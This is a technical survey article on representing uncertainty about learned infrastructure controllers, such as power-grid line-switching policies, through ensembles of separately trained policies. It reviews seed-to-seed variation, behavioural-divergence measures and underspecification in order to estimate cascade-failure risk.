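# Policy ensembles as a representation of uncertainty about a learned controller

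## What does it mean to describe a trained controller by a distribution of policies?

A learned controller is an automatic control system whose decision rule comes from training rather than from an engineer writing it down. To estimate how likely such a controller is to cause a large infrastructure failure, or fail to stop one, an analyst has to simulate its behaviour, often using a single trained copy. A policy ensemble replaces that copy with several separately trained copies, each representing a way the real controller might behave, and the analyst assigns each a probability. The approach draws on machine-learning research into how training runs differ and on engineering research into how uncertain inputs affect the results of a risk calculation. No published study appears to have carried a policy ensemble through a complete simulation of failures across several infrastructures, so the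 full procedure has to be pieced together from separate literatures.

### Policies and training

A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what a controller observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. For example, a controller for a regional power grid might reconfigure the grid after a line fails. It reads which lines are in service and how heavily loaded each one is, then either disconnects one more line or does nothing. Disconnecting a second line changes the routes that power takes through the rest of the network, which can pull flow away from a line near its limit. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that this is cheap because it needs only the remotely controllable circuit breakers that grids already have, while changing generation or demand usually costs money. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained a controller of this kind in *Real-Time Cascade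 Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*. They write its policy as π(A = a | S = s), the probability of action a in state s, where action 0 means doing nothing and action i means disconnecting line i.

Research on such controllers relies heavily on small test grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), for instance, uses one with 14 substations and 20 lines. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI for the milder jobs of monitoring lines and isolating faults, but warns that AI may make erratic decisions in emergencies that are poorly represented in its training data.

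In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's numerical parameters, called weights, to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Zhou and colleagues' reward function subtracts one point for each further round of outages, more for lost lines and lost load, and 100 when a power-flow calculation finds no solution. Imitation learning instead trains a policy to reproduce recorded choices, such as a human operator's. Developers can combine the two methods. One agent that Zetto and colleagues test starts with imitation learning and then moves on to reinforcement learning.

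A training recipe (the algorithm, data or simulator, reward, network and settings) does not determine a single policy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and a trained agent to one rat in a maze. Sibling policies, trained from the same recipe, differ because their networks start from different random weights and because each then learns from different experience, which its own actions partly determine. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, so changing it yields another policy. An evaluation seed fixes only the random events in a test, so changing it exposes the same controller to different random events. Siblings can perform very differently. Patterson and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that performed very badly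 in roughly 5% of runs on a simple task.

### How a cascade runs

In a cascade, one component's failure makes others fail. On a power grid, failures usually spread through overload. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, bring 240 megawatts into a city. If one fails, the other two carry 120 megawatts each. In the simulator that Zhou and colleagues use, a line loaded to ρ times its rating trips with probability 2(ρ − 1) when ρ is between 1 and 1.5, and always trips above that. At ρ = 1.2, each remaining line has a 40% chance of tripping, so the chance of losing at least one in that round is 64% if the two draws are independent. If only one trips, the last line carries all 240 megawatts and is certain to trip in the next round.

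Operators try not to run a grid that way. Under the N−1 criterion, the grid must survive the loss of any single component. With 180 megawatts flowing in, losing one line leaves the other two at 90 each, and neither trips. For this reason, *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) starts its simulated cascades from at least two outages. But if one line has failed and a switching controller opens another, the grid is in the same physical state as after a double outage, and the last line in the example carries all 180 megawatts and is certain to trip.

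Real networks are more complicated than three parallel lines. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, stress that the next line to fail may be far from the last one. In the July 1996 blackout in the western United States, the sequence jumped hundreds of kilometres at several points. They also simulated every pair of outages on a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 branches. Of 4,191,960 pairs, 3,170 led to at least one further outage, or about one in 1,300, so a controller would have had nothing to prevent after most double outages. When a cascade does start, there is some time to act. Zhou and colleagues cite outage records in which successive rounds typically come 10 to 20 minutes apart.

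### The cascade probability of one policy, and of many

The conditional cascade probability p(π) is the probability of a cascade if the controller has policy π. It means little unless the analyst specifies which initiating events it covers and how large a failure must be to count as a cascade. Results from Sami and colleagues on a 39-bus test grid show how strongly it can depend on the size threshold. Across their 100 test scenarios, cascades took out between 13 and 22 lines without any control and between 12 and 19 under their best learned policy, counting lines that the controller itself opened. With a threshold of 10 lines, every scenario counts as a cascade with or without the controller. With a threshold of 20 lines, none do under the learned policy, but some still do without control.

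When the analyst does not know which policy the real controller has, a policy distribution q(π) gives a probability to each possibility. The average cascade probability is then

$$\bar p = \int p(\pi)\, q(\pi)\, d\pi ,$$

and for an ensemble of separately trained policies with weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the integral becomes the sum $\sum_i w_i\, p(\pi_i)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q gives probability 0.9 to a sound policy under which 1% of line losses end in a cascade, and 0.1 to a faulty one under which 30% do. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. No possible controller has a cascade probability of 3.9%. The figure is still the right one for the next line loss, given what the analyst knows.

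Each policy has to run through the simulation separately before the results are averaged. Machine-learning ensembles commonly combine their members' outputs into one decision instead. If ten copies voted on each switching action, nine sound ones would outvote the faulty one every time, and the simulated cascade probability would be near 1%. That estimate would be fair for a controller that takes a vote, but it would understate the risk for a grid that runs only one of the ten.

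### Uncertainty about the policy, and chance

Engineers who assess risk separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory variability, which they treat as chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. The classification therefore depends on the model. In the simulator of Sami and colleagues, the most overloaded line always trips next, so a policy with fixed choices always produces the same cascade from the same operating conditions and initial outages. In Zhou and colleagues' model, whether an overloaded line trips is a matter of chance. For a grid controller, weather, equipment faults and swings in demand normally count as aleatory, and ignorance about π counts as epistemic.

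Uncertainty about the policy is easy to confuse with chance when the policy is stochastic, because its actions are random too. That randomness should be counted in p(π), along with the randomness of the weather. Using the invented numbers again, suppose the analyst knows the policy, and at each line loss it makes a harmful switch with probability 0.1, raising the chance of a cascade from 1% to 30%. Now suppose instead that the policy is deterministic, but there is a 0.1 chance that it is the one that makes the harmful switch every time. Both cases give a 3.9% chance of a cascade for a single line loss, but they differ over two separate line losses. The chance that both end in a cascade is 0.039², or about 0.15%, in the known stochastic case, and 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.30², or about 0.91%, in the unknown deterministic one. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn of this kind of dependence among events,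 which an analysis can miss if it treats epistemic uncertainty as chance. Inspecting the weights would resolve the uncertainty in the deterministic case but not in the stochastic one, where the analyst already knows the policy.

Published error bars do not always show how much results would vary between training runs. Sami and colleagues report standard deviations across test scenarios. Zhou and colleagues report them for the frequency of each action, based on testing the trained agent on different batches of initial states. Both describe only variation in the conditions a policy meets. Zetto and colleagues average their main results over four runs and plot the spread between runs in their learning curves, but the standard deviations in their results table are also across grid scenarios.

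*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) uses the two terms differently, applying them to an agent's own predictions of reward. One of its methods trains several networks and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. That ensemble is part of the controller, whereas in a risk assessment the ensemble belongs to the analyst, and the grid itself may run a single network.

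### Four states of knowledge

q(π) describes different things depending on what the analyst has available. Suppose a utility buys its grid controller from a vendor and hires an analyst to estimate the cascade risk.

If the vendor hands over the deployed weights, q(π) puts all its probability on one policy, and the analyst can simulate that policy directly. The policy includes the code that turns the weights' output into actions. The agents that Sami and colleagues train with policy-gradient methods take the action with the highest probability, but another system could draw at random from the same probabilities. The baseline controller of Zetto and colleagues acts only when the grid's loading passes a threshold of 0.98, and runs up to 250 look-ahead simulations before each move. Changing any of these changes the policy, even if the weights stay the same. When the weights and surrounding code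 are both available, retraining adds nothing to the estimate for today's controller. Retrained copies describe the training recipe, or the replacement that the vendor may install next year. If the deployed policy is the faulty one, its cascade probability is 30%, but averaging over the retrained copies, most of which are sound, would give 3.9%.

A vendor might instead disclose the recipe and keep the weights secret. Then q(π) is the distribution of policies that the recipe produces as the training seed varies, and the analyst can sample from it by training copies. The recipe has to include how the vendor picks the copy to ship, because a company that trains twenty controllers and installs the best scorer draws from a different distribution than one that trains a single controller and installs it. Gaps in the disclosure widen q further. For example, Zhou and colleagues tried nine combinations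 of learning rate and exploration setting on their smaller grid before choosing one, and an outsider who did not know the choice would have to spread probability over several.

An analyst who has only operating logs knows what the controller did in the states it has met. The deployed policy is still one specific policy, as it was when the weights were available, and q(π) expresses how plausible each candidate is given the logs. Candidates that contradict the logs lose weight or are ruled out. But the logs mostly cover quiet days, when the controller does nothing, and many policies do nothing on quiet days. Even in simulated cascades, the most frequent action of the agent that Zhou and colleagues trained was to do nothing. A long log can therefore leave q almost as wide as before on the one question of interest, which is what the controller does when two lines are out and a third is overloaded.

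The utility may also want an estimate before anyone has trained the controller. No deployed policy exists yet, so q(π) is a forecast over the recipes the vendor might adopt as well as over seeds, and part of it has to rest on judgement. This uncertainty is epistemic by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition because waiting would reduce it, but that classification is little help to a planner who must decide now.

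Without the deployed weights, simulating one policy can mislead in a way that more simulation does not cure. Say the analyst knows the recipe, trains one copy and puts it through 1,000 line losses. Nine times out of ten, on the invented numbers, the copy is sound, and the estimate comes out near 1% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. The average that the analyst's own knowledge supports, 3.9%, lies well outside. Running 100,000 line losses shrinks the interval to about 0.9% to 1.1% and makes the result look more trustworthy, because the interval covers only the chance events and leaves out the choice of policy. (A two-loop simulation, which draws a policy first and random events second, keeps both.)

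An analyst with logs would normally fit a single policy to them by imitation, which does little to constrain the policy in states missing from the logs. Its behaviour there depends largely on the analyst's choice of network and training settings, which may differ from the vendor's. For a controller that does not exist yet, a single prototype commits the analyst to one reward, one simulator and one seed. If the vendor later changes the reward, the utility is left with an estimate for a controller it never installs.

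## How differently do controllers from repeated training runs behave?

Estimating cascade risk from one trained controller is safe only if others trained the same way would behave much like it. Most of the published evidence concerns scores. A score averages over everything a controller did in a test, but a cascade can depend on one switching action in the minutes after a line fails, so two controllers with the same score may pose quite different risks.

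### Scores, test episodes and actions

Suppose a developer trains ten grid controllers from one recipe, changing only the training seed, and runs each through 100 simulated weeks. This gives 1,000 returns, where a return is the total reward a policy collects in one test episode. The spread of the ten controllers' average returns is the variation between training seeds. Each controller's 100 returns will also differ, because storms hit only in some weeks and because the policy may act partly at random. Running a single controller with 100 evaluation seeds captures only this variation between episodes. Neither spread shows which actions the controllers chose. To compare actions, the developer has to check what two policies would do in the same state.

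Short tests make it hard to separate variation between seeds from variation between weeks. If a controller's weekly return has a standard deviation of 20 points, its average has a standard error of 2 points over 100 weeks and 10 points over four. Ten identical controllers, each tested on a different set of four weeks, would therefore appear to differ by about 10 points from seed to seed.

Reinforcement-learning researchers worked much of this out on video games and simulated robots in the late 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) examined how results vary with the seed, the network, the settings, the environment's randomness and the implementation of the algorithm. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) examined variation across both seeds and episodes. The researchers trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds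 each, and played 100 games with every trained policy. In one set, all ten policies had much the same distribution of scores, so a researcher who played only a few games with each could have mistaken luck for a difference between seeds. In a set of Space Invaders policies, the scores formed two clusters only when pooled across seeds. On Q\*bert, each policy trained with one of the algorithms had two clusters of its own, and the average score, about 2,425 points, was among those the policies obtained least often.

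### Equal scores, different actions

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) gives a clear example, on a cheap robot arm, of policies that scored equally but behaved differently. Cowling trained several imitation-learning policies to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. One was SmolVLA, a small pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Cowling trained it on the same 50 human demonstrations with four training seeds, then tested each resulting policy on the same ten ball layouts. The four policies succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of ten.

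The two policies that scored 3 failed in different ways. One moved the arm in nine of its ten attempts but delivered the ball in only three. The other moved the arm in only five of its ten attempts and delivered the ball in three. Similarly, a grid controller that often makes the wrong switch could have the same average score as one that often fails to switch when it should. A cascade study would need to distinguish them, because only the wrong switch takes another line out of service.

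*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) visually compares three policies trained with the same procedure to control a simulated running animal, on a task where policies trained by a standard method score well. From an identical starting position, one policy began with a small hop, one walked at first, and one made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump.

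This can happen when training relies on estimates of value. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Suppose that after a line failure, doing nothing and opening line 7 would each give a return of 9.5. One training run estimates these returns as 10 and 9, and another as 9 and 10. Both sets of estimates are nearly right, but a controller that takes the action with the higher estimate will do nothing in the first case and open line 7 in the second. The two controllers will earn the same return as long as the actions remain equally good. If conditions change so that opening line 7 overloads a neighbouring line, only the second controller will cause that overload.

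### A measure of behavioural divergence

Hussing and colleagues define a measure that compares actions directly. For a training algorithm $\mathcal A$, which here plays the part of the training recipe, behavioural consistency is

$$\mathcal V(\mathcal A)=\mathbb E_{\pi^{(i)},\pi^{(j)}\sim\mathcal A}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\big[D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi^{(j)}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\Big].$$

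In a state s, D measures how far apart two policies' action probabilities are. The inner average is over μ, the states that policies from this recipe visit, and the outer average is over pairs of independently trained policies. A low value means that repeated training gives similar behaviour, but not necessarily good behaviour. A recipe that always produced the same useless policy would score zero, so Hussing and colleagues say the measure should always be used with another criterion, such as return.

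For D they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over both directions. In one direction it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{R(a)} ,$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. If one policy does nothing with probability 0.9 and opens line 7 with probability 0.1, and another has those probabilities reversed, the divergence is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76. A divergence of 1 corresponds to probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, which is still a large difference for a controller with two options. The measure breaks down for deterministic controllers, because two policies that always choose different actions have infinite divergence. For those, the share of states in which the two choose differently is more usable.

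The researchers collect states from test episodes of ten separately trained policies and compare every pair of policies on all of these states. If each policy contributes equally, four-fifths of the states in any comparison come from the other eight policies. The measure therefore includes some states that a given policy would not reach by itself, but only states that another of the ten reaches in the ordinary test environment.

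The restriction to visited states matters a great deal for cascade analysis. If a controller acts only above a loading threshold, like the baseline of Zetto and colleagues, every copy does nothing below it. If the grid is above the threshold 1% of the time, two copies that always choose different actions there still agree 99% of the time overall. An analyst could correct for this by counting only the states in which the controller is free to act, though even those would include few double outages. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may vary greatly between runs in unfamiliar states while being consistent along the paths it normally follows. Their measure is designed to cover only those paths.

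### Making training runs more alike

The same researchers also tried to reduce the divergence. Their method relies on policies that choose at random but favour actions with higher estimated value, known as Boltzmann policies:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\!\big(Q(s,b)/\alpha\big)} .$$

The temperature α controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, a policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, so two policies with slightly different estimates can behave in opposite ways. In the earlier example, with estimates of 10 and 9 and α = 0.1, one policy does nothing with probability 0.99995 and the other opens line 7 with the same probability. The KL divergence between them is about 10.

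Hussing and colleagues prove that raising the temperature in proportion to the difference in estimates keeps the policies close. In a state s with a finite number of actions, let both runs use the temperature

$$\alpha(s)=\max\left\{\alpha_{\min},\ \frac{\max_a\big|Q^{(1)}(s,a)-Q^{(2)}(s,a)\big|}{\kappa}\right\},$$

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Then the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is at most 2κ.

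For any action, the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' probabilities has two parts. The first is the difference between the two Q estimates divided by α, which is at most κ because of how the rule sets α. The second is the logarithm of the ratio of the sums in the denominators. Each term in one sum is within a factor of $e^{\kappa}$ of the matching term in the other, so this part is also at most κ. The total is therefore at most 2κ.

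In the line-switching example, the largest difference in estimates is 1, so κ = 0.5 gives a temperature of 2 (assuming the minimum is lower). Each policy now takes its preferred action 62% of the time, and the divergence falls from 10 to 0.12, well within the bound of 1. But the policies are more similar only because they are less decisive, and they still prefer different actions. If the operator always takes the most probable action, as some of the grid controllers of Sami and colleagues do, one controller still does nothing and the other still opens line 7.

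If the operator instead lets each controller choose at random, much of the uncertainty about the policy becomes randomness that p(π) already includes. This also makes harmful switches at several failures in a row less likely.

The theorem also needs both runs' estimates at once, and a developer training a single controller has only one set. Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), the practical version of the method, gets around this with two networks called critics, which many algorithms already train side by side to estimate Q. The gap between the two critics stands in for the gap between two separate training runs:

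$$\alpha_{\mathrm{QED}}(s)=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta(s)}{k\,d},\ \alpha_{\min},\ \alpha_{\max}\right).$$

To compute $\tilde\Delta(s)$, the algorithm samples eight actions from the current policy, takes the absolute difference between the critics for each, and forms an expectile of these differences, a kind of average that here gives extra weight to the larger ones. In the formula, d is the number of action dimensions, and k is a setting for which smaller values give a higher temperature. The clip function keeps the temperature between a minimum of what the ordinary algorithm would have learned and a maximum of 0.2.

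Some evidence supports using the critics in this way. Across the tasks that Hussing and colleagues tested, disagreement between the two critics early in training predicted disagreement between seeds well (R² = 0.77). The comparison is between whole tasks, so it doesn't show how well critic disagreement stands in for seed disagreement in a particular state. Two critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then the gap between them is small and the temperature stays low.

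### What QED achieved, and what it cost

The experiments covered 18 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a one-legged robot hop, with ten training seeds for each task and method. Each training run lasted 2 million steps and was followed by 20 test episodes. The researchers added QED to two base algorithms. SAC-LN is a version of soft actor-critic, a standard method that rewards a policy for staying somewhat random. MAD-SAC builds on the same method but also trains its critics on data generated by a learned model of the environment, which helps the critics evaluate actions the policy has rarely taken.

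Without QED, both algorithms reached high returns, but the divergence between their runs was very large. QED cut the divergence by a factor of about 100. The behaviour did become more alike, but that figure probably overstates by how much, because the divergence can fall a hundredfold without any change in the preferred actions. The policies in the experiments draw each action from a bell curve centred on the preferred action. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are δ apart, the KL divergence is δ²/2σ², so making both curves ten times wider would reduce it by a factor of 100 without moving the centres. To check for this, Hussing and colleagues measured the distance between the MAD-SAC policies' actions over 100-step test runs, and found a large drop there too. On the running task, all the QED policies they show began with the same wide jump.

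With a well-chosen k, the experiments reduced the divergence without a loss of performance, as stated in the paper's summary. Pushing it down to around 1, however, required small values of k, and returns fell by roughly 5% for MAD-SAC and by more than 10% for SAC-LN. The researchers attribute part of the loss to slower learning, since the policy has to keep exploring until the critics agree. They measured returns with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but a risk analyst would most want to see the lowest quarter.

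Policies that acted more alike did not always have more similar returns. For MAD-SAC, return variance, which the researchers track through the width of a confidence interval, shrank by up to 50%. For SAC-LN, it did not shrink, even though the divergence between runs fell. The researchers' explanation is that some SAC-LN runs became unstable and failed to learn, so the loss of performance came from individual bad runs instead of a small decline in all of them.

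A toy problem shows how a higher temperature can cause such failures. The policy chooses a number between −5 and 5, and the reward peaks at −2 and at 2, but the training data contain only choices between −3 and 0. The critics therefore have to extrapolate outside that range, and they overestimate the values there. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy stayed near the data and found the peak at −2. At 0.15, it sampled widely enough for the overestimates to feed back into training, and it drifted towards the overvalued actions. MAD-SAC's extra data guard against this, which is why its runs remained stable as k fell.

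The SAC-LN result gives an analyst building a policy ensemble reason not to substitute one measure for another. A vendor might show that its training runs produce closely matching action probabilities and still have an occasional run that fails outright. QED also changes the training recipe, so an analyst cannot use it to learn about a controller trained without it, because the retrained copies would be more alike than the vendor's own.

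### Telling seeds apart from re-test noise

The robot-arm scores of 3, 9, 3 and 6 each come from only ten attempts, and the same policy's score varies from test to test, so they may overstate the difference between seeds. Cowling measured this variation by running 12 repeat tests of trained policies on the same ten layouts. The two scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed. About 44 would have changed if every attempt had been an independent draw at the policy's average success rate, so a ten-attempt test behaves much like ten such draws.

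Treating the tests that way, Cowling found that four policies with one shared success rate would produce scores as uneven as 3, 9, 3 and 6 about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). Chance alone would give the four scores a variance of about 2.5, but their actual variance is about 8.3.

That result is one of 20 such tests, covering four training recipes and five amounts of data, and Cowling did not correct for their number. About one of the 20 p-values should fall below 0.05 by chance alone. Four did, which suggests that some of the differences between seeds are real but doesn't show which ones. The test compares SmolVLA seeds with coin tosses, but Cowling never re-tested the SmolVLA policies, so the evidence that coin tosses are a fair model comes from other policies. The model looks doubtful for one of those, a Diffusion Policy controller that scored 7 out of 10 and then 2 out of 10 when re-tested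 six days later. The SmolVLA tests all took place on one day, so day-to-day changes cannot explain their spread, though the light at the front camera still varied by a factor of more than two.

The arm's behavior gives better evidence than its success rate. With 200 demonstrations, the four SmolVLA policies failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten attempts, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. Once the arm was moving, their success rates did not detectably differ. The human demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, and Cowling suggests that the training seed affected how strongly each policy learned to wait. SmolVLA starts from pretrained weights, so the seed here changed only the order of the training examples and some random noise, but that was apparently enough to produce the difference.

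Seeds had less effect on the accuracy of the first grasp, which differed detectably between them in only one of 20 comparisons. They often differed in what they did afterwards. With 100 demonstrations, two Diffusion Policy seeds both usually missed on the first grasp, but one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 attempts, while the other reached it in 2 of 20. The two would have looked nearly identical in a test that scored only the first grasp. Grid controllers could plausibly differ in the same way, choosing the same first switch after an outage but acting differently when it fails to relieve the overload.

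Not every recipe showed such differences. Four seeds of ACT, a policy trained from scratch, mostly behaved like repeated tests of a single policy, and so did three models based on a larger pretrained policy called π0.5. Cowling notes that these results limit how large any seed effect could be but do not show that there is none. Ten attempts per seed can reveal only differences about as large as that between 3 out of 10 and 9 out of 10.

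### Evidence from power grids

The infrastructure study closest to a cascade study is *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, by de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025). They trained controllers that prevent overloads by changing how lines connect inside substations, using ten training seeds for each design. The simulation ends when the grid blacks out, so the main score, the number of five-minute steps survived, measures time to failure. In the hardest setting, which uses a small grid with 14 buses (connection points), a simulated opponent also disconnects one of four lines at random for four hours at a time.

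In a design called Greedy-RL, a rule-based program for each substation simulates every available action one step ahead and proposes the best. A learned coordinator then picks one proposal, so only the coordinator varies with the training seed. On the 14-bus grid with the opponent, the training runs split into two groups. One group's performance stayed modest, though better than that of an ordinary single-agent controller. The other group improved steeply and outperformed the purely rule-based controllers by a large margin. No other design's runs split this way. De Mol and colleagues suggest that only some of the simulated outages push the coordinator towards safer choices, and that this may have happened in only some of the runs.

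This is the situation a policy ensemble is meant to represent, with one recipe producing two kinds of controller that differ in how long the grid stays up. The evidence is less firm than it looks, though, because training took so much computation that only two of the ten Greedy-RL runs in this setting finished. Some of the weaker seeds might have improved with more time, in which case the split was between fast and slow learners. A vendor with a fixed computing budget could still face the same split, since it would have to install whatever the run had produced when the budget ran out.

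The researchers plotted an average over the high-performing seeds only, because they reasoned that an average over both groups would describe neither. That makes sense for showing what the design can do, but a utility that does not know which kind of controller it has bought needs to include the weaker group too. For the final test, the researchers used the seed that had done best on a separate set of validation scenarios, which avoids selecting a controller for its luck on the test. The result still describes the best of ten controllers, so it represents a vendor's controller only if the vendor selects in the same way.

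The spread reported with those test results is across grid scenarios and, where there is an opponent, across environment seeds (another name for evaluation seeds). A grid study can report an average over 20 or 30 environment seeds and still have tested only one trained policy. Readers can usually tell whether the spread covers repeated training runs from three numbers: how many policies the researchers trained, how many of those they tested, and how many test episodes each one ran. If a paper gives only a total number of seeds, it is safer to assume they are environment seeds.

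### Evidence from a bus fleet

Bus services have a feedback loop loosely like that in a cascade. More passengers are waiting when a bus is late, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the bus after it catches up. A controller can slow this process by holding buses at stops. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, trained such controllers on a simulated line with 22 stops and repeated the training with three seeds. Some of their variants use several critics to train a single controller.

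The table gives average rewards in thousands, with the spread across seeds. Rewards closer to zero are better. The training figures come from the last 100 episodes of three seeds, and the test figures from ten episodes for each of two seeds.

| Variant in Zhang and colleagues | Training reward, three seeds | Test reward, two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic baseline | −504 ± 30 | −482 ± 28 |
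| RE-SAC, 2 critics | −592 ± 176 | −443 ± 10 |
| RE-SAC, 5 critics | −569 ± 217 | −557 ± 117 |
| RE-SAC, 10 critics | −435 ± 16 | −446 ± 2 |
| RE-SAC, 20 critics | −434 ± 42 | −441 ± 26 |
| "Epistemic-Only" | −926 ± 170 | −863 ± 130 |

How much the training seed matters appears to depend on how the controller is trained. The three runs ended close together with 10 critics but far apart with 2 or 5. In the Epistemic-Only variant, which penalises disagreement among ten critics but omits another part of the method, one seed collapsed far below the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that these differences are between training seeds, not merely between test episodes. Three seeds are too few to estimate any of these spreads precisely, but a gap as wide as that between ±16 and ±217 is hard to explain by sampling alone.

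The two-critic row shows how testing only a few runs can miss a bad one. This variant looks almost as steady as the ten-critic one across its two tested seeds, but the spread over three seeds in training is more than ten times as large. Training and test rewards are not strictly comparable, because the policy explores during training, but the most likely explanation is that the untested seed performed poorly.

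The researchers also tested two controls that involve no learning, each on a single simulated day. Holding no buses gave a reward of −841,000. A simple rule that evens out the gaps between buses gave −437,000, about as good as the best learned controllers. The Epistemic-Only policies averaged −863,000 in testing, so on this measure they were no better than holding no buses.

Other experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how a mean and standard deviation can summarize such results poorly. On a simulated four-legged robot, several settings produced returns above 20,000 with some seeds and close to zero with others. One setting with ten critics had a mean of 6,829 and a standard deviation of 8,586 across five seeds. A bell curve with those values would put about a fifth of the controllers below zero and make a return of around 7,000 typical, but in a split like this most controllers either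 work well or barely work. An analyst who wants a risk estimate to reflect the differences between seeds should therefore ask for each seed's own results. Some papers make those differences harder to judge by reporting standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average and shrink as seeds are added. In their main bus comparison, Zhang and colleagues give a standard error across three seeds, so the standard deviation between seeds is √3, or about 1.7, times as large.

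None of these infrastructure studies gives a cascade probability for each training seed. De Mol and colleagues come closest by reporting survival time, which depends on when a blackout happens. But two controllers with the same average survival time can still have different chances of failing in the first hour after an outage.

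## Why can controllers that agree in normal operation diverge in an emergency?

Grid controllers run under normal conditions nearly all the time, and their training usually covers those conditions far better than double outages. Copies that agree under normal conditions can still diverge after a line fails, because the training data don't specify what a policy should do in states they don't include, and because each action changes the state in which the policy chooses next.

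### Underspecification

Suppose we train two networks on a year of operators' decisions about when to relieve power line 7 by switching. During that year, line 7 ran above 90% of its rating exactly when the city's demand passed 200 megawatts, and the operators switched every time. One network might learn to switch when the line is above 90%, and the other when demand is above 200 megawatts. Both reproduce every decision in the data. Then a neighbouring line fails at night, with demand at 150 megawatts, and pushes line 7 to 98%. The first network switches, but the second does nothing. Since both rules fit the data equally well, the training seed may have determined which one each network learned.

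In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. They distinguish this from the more familiar case in which the wrong rule scores best on the data. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in a set of skin photographs, the best-scoring model will use the ink. Every retrained copy should then go wrong in the same way once the ink is gone, whereas copies from an underspecified procedure go wrong in different ways.

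The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from the first case counts. With invented values, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both models fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

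They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Altering the brightness instead raised the standard deviation only to 0.3 points.

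Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times from identical starting weights, so the seed affected little more than the order of the training examples and some random noise. On new recordings of the same kind as the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of recordings they spread over 8.57 points, and the copy that had done best on the first set did worst. A larger and more varied training set reduced but did not eliminate the seed's influence on how unevenly the model performed across groups of speakers. Going over the same recordings three times instead of once did not help.

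### How arbitrary is the extrapolation?

In the closest evidence on grid controllers, by contrast, five copies of a network all lost accuracy by similar amounts in unfamiliar conditions. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, trained networks to imitate rule-based experts on a 14-bus grid, with five random initialisations for each type of network. The training data covered the full grid and the loss of any one of six lines. They then tested the networks with one of two other lines out of service. A plain, fully connected network matched the expert's action in 76.6% of familiar test states but only 34.7% of unfamiliar ones, while the standard deviation between its five copies rose only from 0.6 to 0.7 points.

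The copies may still have made different mistakes. Two copies that each match the expert 34.7% of the time could do so in entirely different states, and when both are wrong they may take different wrong actions. But the result shows that unfamiliar conditions do not always make the scores of different seeds spread out.

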